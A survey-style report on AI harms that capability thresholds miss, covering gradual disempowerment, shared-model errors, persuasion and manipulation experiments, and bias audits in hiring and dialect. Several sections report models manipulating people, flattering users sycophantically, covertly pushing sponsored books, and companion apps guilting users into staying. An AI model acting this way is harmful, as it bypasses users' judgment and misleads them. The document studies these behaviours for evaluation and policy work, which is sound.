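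Developers sometimes know the setting in which their model will be used. A company that sells its own companion chatbot or a product for hospitals knows roughly who will use it, and can test it with them in mind. It knows much less when it sells access to a general model that thousands of other businesses build into their own products, or when it publishes the model for anyone to download.

### Harms that make later harms worse

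In the chatbot example, one $50 loss doesn't affect the next, so the total harm is the sum of the losses, but other harms interact. A false news story may do little damage on its own, but if many such stories leave people distrusting every source, they may not believe a later warning about an epidemic.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies this idea to the largest possible harms. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it cannot recover from. The paper compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but their combined effect may be irreversible.

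Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Manipulation, surveillance, job losses and insecure household devices have left people distrustful and economies fragile. Cyberattacks then black out power grids on three continents, markets crash, and governments are too divided to respond together. Frontier safety policies cover the cyberattacks but not most of the earlier damage that makes the disaster a collapse.

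One objection is that nobody could track so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, with early warnings of instability. The reply shows why such monitoring is needed but not that it would work, and the paper leaves open which signals would reveal an approaching collapse. The scenario is a thought experiment, and the paper doesn't estimate how likely such a collapse is.

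Harm can also accumulate within one person's conversations with a chatbot. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine a user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. But over many sessions the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and offers more of them, until the user finds it hard to consider any other. The paper calls the tendency to underestimate such harms "trajectory neglect" and attributes it to safety work's focus on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents.

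They give three reasons why such harms are hard to see:

- salience: an investigator can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual loss of confidence or independence leaves no comparable record;
- attribution: if a user becomes more isolated, the chatbot may be a cause of the isolation, a response to it, or both;
- measurement: researchers must choose an outcome, a baseline and a period of study, and an average may hide a group that is doing badly.

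Li and colleagues do not rank accumulative risks above existential ones, and they accept that a change in a user is not in itself evidence of harm. Good advice is often meant to change people, and some studies have found that AI companions briefly reduce loneliness. They use research on social media as a guide to what to look for in chatbots, without assuming that the effects are the same. Their case study links excessive agreement, loss of privacy and manipulation in a chain, but they say that existing studies do not establish the whole chain. Trajectory neglect is therefore best read as a criticism of inferring from a clean set of sampled replies that a product is safe to use every day for a year.

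*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without any sudden jump in AI capabilities or any plot by AI systems. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and those workers are also customers and taxpayers. If AI did most of the work, companies would have less need to please people as workers or customers, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens.

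Competition would make the process hard to stop, because firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that didn't. Companies that gained economic power could also use it to push laws and public opinion toward further automation. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people might at first grow richer while their influence shrank, which would help hide the change.

AI systems able to replace most workers would probably already have crossed the thresholds for automated AI research, so a capability threshold might not miss this process entirely. But the safeguards those thresholds trigger, such as protecting a model from theft, do nothing to preserve people's wages or political influence. Similarly, Shah and colleagues, writing from inside a frontier developer, leave "structural risks" out of their approach because changing one person's behavior or one system's safeguards would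 not have prevented them, and because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts both Kasirzadeh's scenario and gradual disempowerment because in each, feedback only reinforces the risk and society slides toward disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organize against it and sometimes fight over it, so that trends stall or reverse. This is a good reason to distrust the predictions, but it does less to defend capability thresholds, since the resistance Jedlička describes comes from people and institutions outside the developer's policy.

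### When many institutions use the same model

Shared models can concentrate harm on the same people. Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses one good borrower in ten. If their errors are independent, all five refuse only one good borrower in 100,000. If all five follow the same model's decisions, they all refuse the same one in ten. The lenders make the same number of mistakes in both cases, but with a shared model, a borrower whom one lender wrongly refuses cannot get a loan from the other four either, and may have to give up buying a house.

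Few institutions can afford to build their own automated systems, as *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) notes, so they have a reason to share. Sharing does not always produce identical decisions, though. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that sharing training data reliably made the same people more likely to lose out everywhere, but the results for sharing a model were mixed and depended on how each user adapted it. Buying from different developers may not prevent this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same errors.

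*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that decision-makers can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives for each of them alone. Roughly, when two firms judge applicants separately, the second may hire a strong candidate whom the first underrated, but when they share a ranking, both underrate the same person.

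The best reply comes from a later paper that Raghavan co-wrote. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people left without one. For example, three candidates might apply to two firms that each hire one person. A given candidate misses out in two of the six possible orders if the firms share a ranking, and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of orders if they rank separately, so the chance is one in three either way.

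Sharing an algorithm may even help applicants. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a large job market and finds that a shared algorithm matches more applicants to their first choice, although employers hire people they value less. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every decision comes from one ranking.

Their reply is strongest for jobs, where rejecting one applicant means another gets the offer, and weaker where the number of places is not fixed. They accept that a shared algorithm would exclude more people if each employer hired everyone above a set score, but they consider this unrealistic because it implies that the number of jobs would change. But lenders may approve every borrower who passes a set score. Medical diagnoses are not rationed either, and a patient who asks for a second opinion gains little if the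 second doctor consults the same model.

Even with a fixed number of jobs, it matters who misses out. Bone and colleagues found that some groups of applicants were more likely than others to be excluded by every model tested, mainly because of age. They conclude that evaluating models one at a time is not enough. A capability evaluation has the same limitation, because its result is the same whether one employer uses the model or 10,000 do.

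### How far developers could extend their thresholds

A defender of frontier safety policies can reply that the policies need not be limited to a few extreme capabilities. Developers could add lower tiers, as Google DeepMind has done with its tracked levels. They could set rate limits, meaning ceilings on how often a model may behave harmfully. They could also adopt monitoring triggers that require action when data from real use shows a problem. The table gives an assessment of which arguments each extension would answer.

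| Extension | Small losses that add up | Capability is not propensity | Context | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower capability tier | Partly, if the harm grows with ability | No | No | No |
| Rate limit | Yes, if it reflects the number of uses | Yes | Only in settings that testers cover | No |
| Monitoring trigger | Yes, if the losses show up in the data | Yes, after release | Partly | Partly |

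A lower capability tier would help with harms that depend on the model's skill. For example, a developer could set a tier for models persuasive enough to run ordinary scams. A lower tier would not help with biased hiring, because that harm does not depend on how skilled the model is.

Rate limits would deal with bias more directly. A developer could adopt an acceptable band like the one Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe, and require that changing the name on a CV shift the callback rate by no more than one percentage point in either direction. A limit could also take account of scale, though someone would first have to decide how large a total loss was acceptable. To keep losses in the chatbot example below $100 million a year, the fault could occur in no more than about one in 180,000 conversations, and testers would need roughly 550,000 trials without the fault to confirm that rate.

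Monitoring uses the many conversations that take place after release, so it avoids the shortage of trials and gives developers more context. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that spotting misuse afterwards is much easier than building safety into a model, because an investigator can look at hundreds of queries from one account. For gradual harms, Li and colleagues suggest looking for patterns such as repeated unjustified agreement or increasingly narrow recommendations, and matching the response to the problem. An assistant that keeps relying on a mistaken assumption about a user, for instance, could ask the user to correct it. They warn that this kind of monitoring requires sensitive user histories and could itself threaten privacy.

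Rate limits and monitoring triggers would keep the if-then structure of a frontier safety policy without using capability as the proxy for risk. The four arguments therefore count against relying on capability thresholds alone, but not against a policy with other kinds of trigger.

Accumulation is the hardest of the four to bring into any one company's policy. Kasirzadeh proposes central oversight of advanced AI development and a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks that spread between banks. If five developers each monitored their own model, none would know that lenders using the five models had all refused the same borrower, but a banking regulator with access to the lenders' records could find out.

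## Experiments on persuasion and manipulation

Researchers can study manipulation directly by paying people to talk to a chatbot, randomly assigning the chatbot's goal, and measuring what those people believe or do afterwards. In such experiments, ordinary models have changed people's opinions and choices. Since OpenAI and Anthropic set no capability level for persuasion, even a striking result may create no duties under their policies.

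*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines persuasion as any influence meant to change what a person believes or does. Such a change is not a harm in itself. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the person can weigh, as when a doctor shows a patient the results of a drug trial. Manipulation gets around the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts, as when a salesperson invents a deadline.

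Akbulut and colleagues consider manipulation harmful even when it fails, because the process bypasses a person's judgment. They count harmful outcomes, such as a bad investment, separately. Most experiments measure only how much people's beliefs or behavior changed, which does not show whether either kind of harm occurred.

### Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, measured both. They ran nine three-phase studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, all using Gemini 3 Pro.

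In the first phase, participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Some rated a public policy, such as letting British police use live facial recognition. Others divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects.

In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. The first group only read cards arguing for one side. The second talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of persuading them to take one side but was told not to deceive them or make things up. For the third, the researchers explicitly instructed the model to use manipulative techniques, such as false urgency and appeals to guilt or fear.

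In the third phase, participants gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or staking a $1 bonus on their investment plan. The researchers then explained the study's real purpose.

The table shows how many participants changed their beliefs, as calculated from the published results. A belief counts as stronger if the participant's rating moved at least halfway from its starting point to the end of the scale on the same side. It counts as reversed if the rating crossed the midpoint.

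| Subject and change | Cards only | Model with a hidden goal | Model with manipulative instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, stronger | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance, reversed | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy, stronger | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Public policy, reversed | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health, stronger | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health, reversed | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Compared with the cards, the model had a large effect in finance, a smaller one in public policy and a mixed one in health. Participants who talked to the manipulative model changed their minds about as often in health as in finance, although Google's announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), describes the model as least effective on health. The cards' results differed more between the two topics, with 58% of readers strengthening their beliefs in health and only 17% in finance.

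Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison group may explain part of the gap. They presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group, which participants may have found more convincing than the analysts' views on the finance cards. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, possibly because its built-in safeguards made it stick to the information it was given.

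Actions changed less than beliefs. In finance, 62% of participants who talked to the manipulative model staked some of their bonus, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. In public policy, 40% agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34%, but donations did not rise significantly. The model had no significant effect on either action measured in health.

The researchers also distinguished efficacy, meaning how often people changed their beliefs or behavior, from the model's propensity to use manipulative techniques. In the public policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained such a technique when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a goal. Yet the two versions changed beliefs at almost the same rate, so a test of propensity alone would have made the first look far more dangerous than the second.

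Some techniques may backfire. Participants changed their beliefs less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These findings are best treated as hypotheses, because they are correlations and the researchers did not correct for how many they tested. The propensity figures are also approximate, because a second model did the counting and was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on difficult ones.

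Participants in India also differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, whereas the British and American results were often similar. On health and public policy, Indian participants were more willing to act even though fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. These comparisons pool the different conditions, so they do not show how much of the difference was due to the model.

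The study does not establish how long the effects lasted or whether they would cause damage. Participants completed everything in one session. The funds, supplements and charities were fictional because deliberately harming participants would have been unethical. King connects the tests to the manipulation level in Google's policy but does not say what score would put a model at that level.

### What makes a model persuasive

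The largest experiments concern politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, moved the average rating by almost 12 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

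The researchers then tested what raised or lowered the effect:

- size: a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points;
- later training: two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points;
- choosing among replies: having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 drafts added 2.3 points to freely downloadable models;
- instructions: telling models to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points;
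- personalization: giving models information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average.

Models told to use facts became more persuasive but less accurate. With those instructions, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, since one model became less accurate but no more persuasive when the researchers told it to invent information.

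Facts also appear to have accounted for much of AI's persuasive effect on voters. Akbulut and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues (2025) persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland with AI systems that presented relevant facts and evidence.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders, including the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved participants 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the models moved them a further 4.6 points. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

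The models were no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters when the researchers limited them to messages of about 50 words and made them wait about a minute and a half before replying, as the debaters typically did. Without these limits, a model averaged 294 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. A simple change to the product therefore removed a large part of the effect without making the underlying model less capable.

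Whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were false. This makes persuasion harder to distinguish from manipulation. An argument built on factual claims looks like rational persuasion, but readers cannot properly weigh the claims when many are false and they cannot tell which.

Most of each effect faded over time. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the later experiments, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The remaining shift is evidence that some people really changed their minds, since participants who only wanted to please the researchers would have had little reason to keep up the new opinion for months.

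### From opinions to actions

A model may change people's opinions without changing their behavior, or the reverse. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 British adults and had models ask them to sign one of eight real petitions, about subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. In the first study, participants whom a model asked to sign were 12.8 percentage points more likely to do so than those who had a neutral conversation. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely.

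The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The researchers found no significant correlation between the two effects across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study, or across eight strategies in the second. With so few combinations, they could have missed a moderate one. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

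The models changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but increased signatures mainly among people who already supported it. A test that measures only opinions might not detect this mobilization at all, even though a campaign may care more about getting supporters to act than about converting opponents.

In the last experiment that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran, participants had a conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral conversation. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered a new chance to donate and detected no effect from either the canvassers or the model.

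*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment on commercial pressure, which is closer to the earlier example of a shopping assistant that steers its customers. In the experiment, 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book to receive afterward. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

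On an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of participants picked a sponsored book. Only slightly more, 26.8%, did so when a chatbot displayed those books first without recommending them. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, the figure rose to 61.2%. Warning participants and labeling the books as sponsored lowered it to 55.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the chatbot was told to hide what it was doing, 40.7% of participants still picked a sponsored book, and only 14.6% reported noticing any bias.

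The experiment is stronger evidence of covert influence than of harm. Participants could trade their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely to keep it as the others. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the rest on average. A retailer that used the same method to sell overpriced or unsuitable products would do more harm, even with an equally capable model.

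### Sycophancy and reluctant goodbyes

In the experiments described so far, someone gave the model a goal, but a model can be sycophantic, meaning that it flatters the user or agrees with them excessively, without one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) described two experiments on the effects of sycophancy. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third, for a total of 2,405 participants in the United States.

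The researchers first measured how sycophantic 11 leading models were. From an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, they selected 2,000 posts in which the forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behavior in 51% of these cases.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in such a conflict and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Afterward, those who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. Neither a warmer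 style of reply nor telling participants that the reply came from a person made a significant difference.

Participants rated the flattering replies as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer that trained its models on user ratings could therefore make them more sycophantic without intending to. The sycophantic model also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which Cheng and colleagues suggest may help explain why participants felt less need to make amends.

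These experiments measured participants' intentions right after one conversation, so it is unknown whether people later apologized. They also compared two kinds of advice without a group that got none, so the non-sycophantic model may have produced part of the gap by making people more self-critical. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) reports a three-week trial with both a neutral model and a group without AI.

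Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, provide a clearer case of manipulation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o pose as a user on six popular apps, chat briefly and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers judged the replies. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. These replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, for example, or hinted at something the user would miss. The researchers found no manipulative replies on the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being.

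One experiment tested whether an AI companion's reply to a farewell can keep users from leaving. 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Participants who got a polite goodbye in return stayed for another 16 seconds on average. Those whose companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing stayed for 98 seconds, and those whose companion pleaded with them not to go stayed for 42 seconds.

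Curiosity kept people in the conversation after the hint, and anger led some to send more messages, but enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers examined 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in three-quarters of them the person had repeated that they wanted to leave. This comes close to the definition of manipulation in both process and outcome, although people lost only a minute or so of their time.

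The experiment may not match ordinary use, since participants had to stay for 15 minutes and say goodbye. In three sets of earlier chatbot conversations, users said goodbye only 12% to 23% of the time. The tactics could also backfire on the company, since in a further experiment they made people more inclined to stop using the app.

### From a change of mind to damage

The same ability can do good, as when a model's persuasiveness led to Save the Children receiving more money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite experiments in which conversations with AI led people to reject conspiracy beliefs, and others in which such conversations led people to adopt them. A test of persuasiveness could give the same score to a chatbot that corrects false beliefs and one that spreads them.

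Participants were also paid to take part, which gave them a reason to stay engaged that voters would lack. In the comparison with human persuaders, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would spend that long discussing housing policy with a campaign's chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who encounter a message usually varies far more than its persuasiveness, so reach may matter more for mass persuasion. This is a good reason to doubt that the political effects would be as large in an election.

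The difficulty of finding an audience is a weaker reason to dismiss the results on flattery, shopping and companion apps. People choose to use these products, often with a decision to make or a problem to discuss, so the company already has an audience. The effects may be smaller outside an experiment, or larger if users come back every day.

Randomized trials provide strong evidence that current models can influence people, but much weaker evidence of how much harm this causes. A shift of 1.9 points on a 100-point scale of agreement does not mean that 1.9% of people would vote differently. Such a shift could matter in a close election if a campaign reached enough voters, but the experiments did not measure votes.

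### Where a threshold could go

These designs could still help a developer write a better threshold. Randomized trials can measure the changes in belief and behavior that Google's critical level requires. Slanted cards or a human persuader provide a baseline for measuring what the model adds. Petitions and donations test behavior, and a second survey months later can show whether the effects last. The other part of Google's definition, additional harm on a severe scale, would require separate evidence about who would use the model and how many people they would reach.

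Any single cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary. A developer might, for example, set one at an average shift of 10 points in political opinion. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o would have fallen below it, at 8.6 points, and the March 2025 version would have exceeded it. The average model would have been below it with a basic instruction to persuade and above it with an instruction to use facts. A customer could therefore move a model above the cut-off by changing a sentence in its instructions.

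Testing the model at its best, as capability evaluations do, would avoid this problem, but the result would depend heavily on how hard the testers tried and what they measured. The best methods for changing opinions, for example, produced fewer signatures. The result would also be imprecise. Even with more than 1,000 debater conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the models' lead over the debaters ran from 3.1 to 6.1 points. That margin of 1.5 points either way is about what a tenfold increase in training computation adds.

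A threshold set at persuading people better than expert humans do would not separate current models from more dangerous successors, because current models have already crossed it in text conversations. With biological weapons, a developer can look for a fairly distinct step, such as a novice becoming able to complete a task that used to require an expert. Persuasion has no obvious step of this kind, because each improvement changes a few more minds.

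A cut-off based only on effect size also ignores how many people a model reaches. In an invented example, a model that shifted 10 million people by 5 points each would change opinion more in total than one that shifted 1 million people by 15 points each, but only the second would exceed the 10-point cut-off. A developer might therefore prefer several levels, with safeguards that increase with both the size of the effect and the number of people exposed.

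A limit on the rate of manipulation would be easier to set for a particular product. A companion app could be required to keep manipulative replies to farewells below 2%, however persuasive its model is. Flourish produced none in 200 attempts, which by the rule of three puts its rate below 1.5% with 95% confidence, so at least one app on the market could already meet that standard.

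## Audits of bias and tests of privacy

Unlike experiments on persuasion, tests for bias don't need human participants. Researchers can give a model thousands of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. To test for loss of privacy, they can ask it to identify people whose names the researchers already know. Ordinary models have produced worrying results in both kinds of test, but none of those results would trigger a threshold in the frontier safety policies of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

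### How a paired audit works

In a paired audit, researchers prepare two versions of a document that differ only in a marker of group membership, such as a name or a dialect, and compare the decisions that follow. Any consistent difference in those decisions must come from the marker. Economists first used the method on human employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. Those with names common among White Americans received 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans.

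Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied this method to 14 language models. They matched invented candidates to about 6,000 real American job postings and had each model answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. The results for the oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, show how the arithmetic works. Of 24,024 pairs:

- in 953, only the candidate with the White-associated name got an interview;
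- in 443, only the candidate with the Black-associated name did;
- in the other 22,628, both candidates got the same answer.

The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. If employers used this model to screen a million applicants with Black-associated names, about 39,670 would lose an interview they would have got with a White-associated name, and about 18,440 would gain one. The net loss would be about 21,230 interviews.

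The effect of a percentage-point gap on an applicant's chances depends on how often applicants succeed overall. GPT-3.5-turbo approved about 91% of candidates, so a two-point drop barely changed a candidate's chances. The gap in the 2004 experiment was slightly larger, at 3.2 points, but callbacks were so rare that White-named applicants were 50% more likely to get one.

The net figure can also hide decisions that changed with the name. With GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, the name changed the outcome in 7.4% of pairs. The model had no significant racial gap because the differences nearly canceled out, with 871 pairs favoring the White-associated name and 904 the Black-associated one. Some of these differences may have nothing to do with race, since two names from the same group might also get different answers. An auditor could check this by running same-group pairs as a comparison.

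### Hiring audits of recent models

Gao and colleagues found that the direction of bias reversed after 2023. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favored Black-associated names and four showed no clear racial gap. Most also favored women. The table shows the gaps for six of the 14 models, in percentage points.

| Model | Released | Racial gap | Gender gap | Pairs in which the race-associated name changed the answer |
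|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.1, favoring White | 1.9, favoring men | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | Not significant | 5.8, favoring women | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.0, favoring Black | 0.8, favoring women | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 1.0, favoring Black | 2.1, favoring women | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | Not significant | Not significant | 7.4% |
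| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1.6, favoring Black | 0.7, favoring women | 5.9% |

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected for the bias in the raw data and then moved toward neutrality. OpenAI's models fit that account, but GLM-5.1 still has a clear gap despite being newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The audit mostly covered small or fast models, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in OpenAI's newer ones, so the strongest current systems may behave differently.

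The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that an instruction not to discriminate brought bias close to zero in simple tests. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared despite the instruction, always favoring Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

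The racial gap in Mistral Small, a freely downloadable model, rose from 2 points to 11 when Karvonen and Marks added details about Meta. That increase is larger than the difference of about 5 points between the two most opposed models in Gao and colleagues' racial audit. The same details produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These gaps disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, but the top-10% rule brought them back. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but the bias persisted when they deleted it.

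The researchers looked at 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either, so reading it did not help detect the bias.

What did work was editing the model's internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for text about Black people and for text about White people, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction, u, along which the model represents race. They then shifted each new activation, v, to a neutral point on that direction:

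v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the activation's position along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the groups averaged 2 and 6, for example, the edit would put every applicant at 4 and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was an alumni group at a historically Black college, a clue that deleting names would not remove. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The method requires access to a model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could test it only on downloadable models. An employer using a closed model would depend on the developer to apply it.

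A more recent audit, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), tested four models on 210 CVs and found little or no bias linked to race, ethnicity or Indian surnames associated with protected castes. With so few CVs, a gap of a point or two would be hard to detect. When a model compared two CVs, their order affected which one it chose, which is a concern for hiring tools in general. An auditor who always put the White-named candidate first could mistake this order effect for racial bias, or miss a real bias that ran the other way. Running every pair in both orders avoids the problem.

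Some hiring tools don't use a chatbot but convert each CV and job description into a list of numbers and rank candidates by how closely the two lists match. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) simulated screening with models of this kind. Some of them discriminated significantly by race and gender, and Black men fared especially badly. Recent chat models usually show the opposite bias, so an employer cannot assume that its own software is biased in the same direction as the models in a published audit.

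### Dialect as a marker

Dialect, like a name, can signal a person's race. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested 12 models with tweets in African American English and standard American English, including about 2,000 pairs with the same meaning. They put each tweet into a prompt that did not mention race, such as "A person who says this tends to be", and measured how likely the model was to continue with particular words.

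The models linked African American English to words such as "lazy" and "stupid" and to less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Courts do not decide cases this way, so these figures are evidence of an association in the models but do not estimate its effect on sentencing.

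Larger models processed the dialect better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make models more helpful and less offensive, improved the models' associations with African Americans when a prompt named the group, but had no clear effect on their associations with the dialect. A developer that tested only for open racism could have concluded that it had solved the problem.

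Those models are now old, GPT-4 being the most recent, but later studies have found the same type of bias:

- Kondapally and Smerdon (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found more bias when a model compared tweets in the two dialects than when it judged each alone. Extra training for fairness reduced the average gap on some traits for single tweets, but did not work consistently for comparisons.
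- Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested judgments about housing and added two Nigerian varieties of English. They found bias related both to race and to the prestige of the variety.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) offers some possible causes. It reports that African American English makes up at most 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because filters remove it. The scoring models developers use to train chatbots are also about 4% less accurate, on average, with text in the dialect.

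A model could therefore pass an audit based on names and still score a cover letter lower because of its dialect. Names also carry little information about age, the main source of exclusion in Bone and colleagues' experiment.

### Human reviewers and shared errors

Many employers rely on people to catch a model's mistakes. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) mentions a survey in which 80% of organizations with AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

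In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard with 528 people recruited online. Each participant had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for a job. Four candidates had similar qualifications, two of them White and two Asian, Black or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. A fair process would therefore produce a White majority about half the time.

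Without AI recommendations, participants filling high-status jobs picked a White majority 49% of the time. When simulated recommendations favored White candidates about 74% of the time, a rate based on the behavior of real models, participants picked a White majority 75% of the time. The figure was 90% when the recommendations always favored White candidates and 9% when they always favored the other candidates. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor followed them in some conditions.

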